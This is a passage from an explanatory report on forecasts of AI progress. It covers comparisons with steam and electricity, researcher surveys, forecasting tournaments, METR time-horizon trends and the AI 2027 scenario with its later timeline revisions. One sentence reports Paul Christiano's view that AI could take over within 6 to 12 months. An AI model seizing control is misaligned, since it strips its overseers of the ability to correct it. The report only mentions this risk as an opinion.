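The steam dates come from Nicholas Crafts, who calculated in 2004 that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830 and about 0.4 percentage points a year at its peak. The delays seem to get shorter, but there are only three cases and their starting points are debatable. Counting from the first commercial computers, in 1951, instead of from the microprocessor makes the computer's delay about 44 years, longer than electricity's.

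A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is much like a factory that ran its old shafts from one big electric motor. The larger gains probably require redesigning the work, which the company may put off as long as the old arrangement is profitable. Otherwise, AI should spread faster than electric motors did. It runs on computers and networks that most offices already have, so few users need a new building. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users within three years of its release, while electric motors were still marginal in factories 17 years after the first power stations. Unlike a motor, AI can also do some of the redesign, such as writing the software that a new process needs.

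If AI took as long as electricity to produce a surge in productivity, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the surge would come in the 2060s, or in the late 2040s if it took as long as the microprocessor. Even a delay one third as long as the microprocessor's would last until about 2030, so the small gains measured so far are consistent with either a slow or a fairly fast transformation.

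## Expert surveys and forecasts, and how they have fared

Researchers also ask people who follow AI closely how fast they expect it to advance, and some of those forecasts are now old enough to check.

### How wording changes the date

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs and averaged the curves.

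"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" surveyed AI researchers in 2023. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, assuming science continues without major disruption. Similar surveys had put that date at 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so it moved 13 years earlier in a single year after barely changing in the previous six. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later.

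Some respondents instead forecast when machines could take over every occupation. Together they gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, about 70 years later than the forecast for tasks, even though an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap, which also appeared in the two earlier surveys.

The 2047 date also depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Respondents put even odds of machines doing every task 17 years away when they were given a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when they were given a year and asked for a probability. The published date gives both forms equal weight. The shift between 2022 and 2023 still looks like a real change of opinion, because even 34 years is less than the 37 that the combined 2022 survey gave. Enthusiasm for the topic probably didn't distort the 2047 date much, since the journal version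 of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

### A panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records in past forecasting contests). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

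The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the date with even odds to around 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%).

Forecasts of how a panel will judge progress can be mistaken for forecasts of progress itself. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post for its expert panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would later judge that progress to have been rapid. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 20% of the panel to call it rapid would answer 20%. The institute corrected the post after critics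 pointed out the error.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are already testable. Experts expected the horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median forecast for when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of a working week. The 80% horizon is usually about a fifth as long, which would put Astra's close to eight hours already.

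Experts whose forecasts about software were years too late may also be predicting AGI too late. They could reasonably reply that the panel's definition of AGI requires skill in every desk job, and that performance on software tasks is weak evidence about most of those jobs.

### Predicting test scores

Forecasters had also underestimated AI in an earlier contest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters between June and October 2022 and rewarded accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well overall.

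On AI, both groups were too cautious, superforecasters especially. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that models actually reached on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
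| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the three results were independent, the chance of all three would be 2.3% using the experts' probabilities and 0.13% using the superforecasters'. But the same better models raised all three scores, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to three.

By the end of 2024, forecasters expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand a year later. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made statistical forecasts for nearly the same date. They compared six methods, which started from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two methods predicted the benchmark score directly. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either a combined benchmark score or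 an Elo rating, which comes from users choosing the better of two models' answers. For release date and Elo, the equations are

Elo = c × date + d, score = σ(e × Elo + f),

where σ is again the logistic function and the other letters are fitted constants.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models, sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Predicting the combined score from the date, and then performance from that score, gave the smallest typical error, 8.2 percentage points. Using Elo as the intermediate step gave 9.5, and predicting performance directly from the date gave 12.5. Both two-step methods were less accurate when they started from compute instead of the date, probably because the date also reflects better algorithms. For their forecasts,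 they used date and Elo because both were available for nearly every leading model.

| End of 2025 | Statistical forecast | Median of 421 people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
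| FrontierMath | – | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | – | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | – | 2% | 0.6% |

The statistical forecast was 6 points too high on software repairs and 16 too low on cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity error was well above the typical error in the tests. Some of those tests covered only two months, so they are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be. The first two statistical figures assume agents tuned to the benchmark. With a simple agent program, the forecasts were 54% and 55%. For RE-Bench, the researchers had data only from lightly tuned agents, which partly explains why their forecast was so far off. They had also warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low.

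The 421 forecasters predicted benchmark results well but were less accurate about other outcomes. They underestimated revenue by almost half, mostly because they extrapolated growth of 2–3× a year and actual growth was about 4.8×. They overestimated public concern about technology roughly threefold. The experts who forecast the result of METR's 2025 trial made a worse overestimate, because they got the direction of the effect wrong.

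### Two forecasters' corrections

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey, but her next forecast looked too low within weeks. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring it to just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

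GPT-6 Astra reached her 80th percentile about four months early, so her first forecast was clearly too low. Her correction may turn out slightly too high. At the doubling time METR reported in November, a horizon of 40 hours in September would grow to about 80 by the end of the year, although METR's estimates at this length are too uncertain to tell 80 hours from 100.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, particularly underestimated AI progress on easily checked software tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that he had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now appear to be around 20 times as long. The error is 2.3 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, horizons look two or three times shorter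 than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt's forecast of slower horizon growth has also not come true so far.

AI companies, by contrast, may have expected progress to come too quickly. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt argued that Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by that date was unlikely to come true. The date is now very close, and in November no public model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

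### From a time horizon to the year 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding in early 2027 and soon surpassing people at everything. The year came partly from the judgement of one person, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

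The group also built a model based on METR's time horizons. They chose a horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder, worked out how many doublings away it was, and estimated how long those doublings would take, allowing for help from AI along the way. In the model, each doubling could also take less time than the last. The following invented example starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of four months.

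| Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (256 hours) | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 doublings (131 years of work) | 80 months | 35 months |
| Infinite horizon | Never | 40 months |

On the faster curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so the choice of target hardly matters. This follows from the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, whatever the starting horizon. A few early data points aren't enough to distinguish the two curves, even though the curves give dates that are years apart.

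There is still a reason to expect some acceleration. Cotra points out that people can nearly always split a year-long project into shorter pieces, so an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because splitting up a project well is itself a long task. The AI Futures Project now counts the dispute over the curve among the method's "huge weaknesses", along with the difficulty of saying what horizon would be enough to automate coding.

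The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, almost two years later than in the scenario. Lifland's personal median was 2030. A graph that the group shared also contained an error. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a correct curve for the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had drawn.

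Across all the scenario's numerical predictions, the February 2026 review estimated that real progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change predicted to take 13 months took about 20. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%, and OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. By August, the AI Futures Project estimated the overall pace at 70–90% of the predicted pace. By mid-2026, China had not merged its AI projects under state control, although the scenario had predicted that it would, and a survey used to track public attention to AI showed no increase.

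### Shorter, longer and shorter again

By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He moved the date to mid-2028 in April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August.

For the August forecast, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, relied less on time horizons and more on uplift. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding 2× as fast, that this gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20×:

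log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

or May 2028. If uplift were only 1.2× today, the same sum would take 33 months. The full model gives earlier dates because it also includes AI's effect on the pace of research. Time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates, which the group found encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

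| August 2026 forecast for an automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it.

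Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7×. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

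To get a date, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7× estimate. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered result deserves less weight because it relies on rare runs of a model that had just failed, for reasons they haven't established.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli rejects the new forecast. He argues that METR's evidence concerns AI research and doesn't show whether an AI that excels at research could quickly master other work. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. He doubts the large uplift that its staff report because, by his calculation, if AI made each researcher 7× as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give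 up AI.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its frontier models instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute, which Tadepalli converts to an uplift of about 1.3×. This understates AI's total effect because GPT-5.2 was already helping the researchers, but it is a useful check on informal polls in which people estimate the multiple directly.

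### Who forecasts, and whether to correct them

Half of the 421 people in the 2025 survey expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The institute's experts gave 2050 for an easier milestone that excludes physical work. Much of that difference probably comes from who took part. The 2025 survey recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and most respondents with professional or academic experience in AI had five years or less.

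In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's developments about as well as those who expected it later. A good record over one year can't show which group is right about the long run, because someone can forecast benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about how much those scores matter.

Agreement among forecasters can also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months. Their revisions and the AI Futures Project's all followed METR's report, so together they are much weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) set out the sceptical case in September, before that report. Tadepalli calls people's revisions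 "suspiciously asymmetric", though the AI Futures Project, at least, had moved its dates later before moving them earlier again.

Past errors justify some adjustment, but it should depend on the question. Revenue forecasts have been too low, and forecasts of public concern too high. Benchmark forecasts were much too low in 2022 but roughly right for 2025, so applying a fixed correction based on the 2022 error would have made the 2025 forecasts worse. Lifland ran into the same problem. His caution about the *AI 2027* model seemed justified, so in August he again set his forecast later than his model's, though by less. By November he was expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Wider ranges would have helped more than a correction in either direction, especially in the model that gave METR's result less than a 4% chance.
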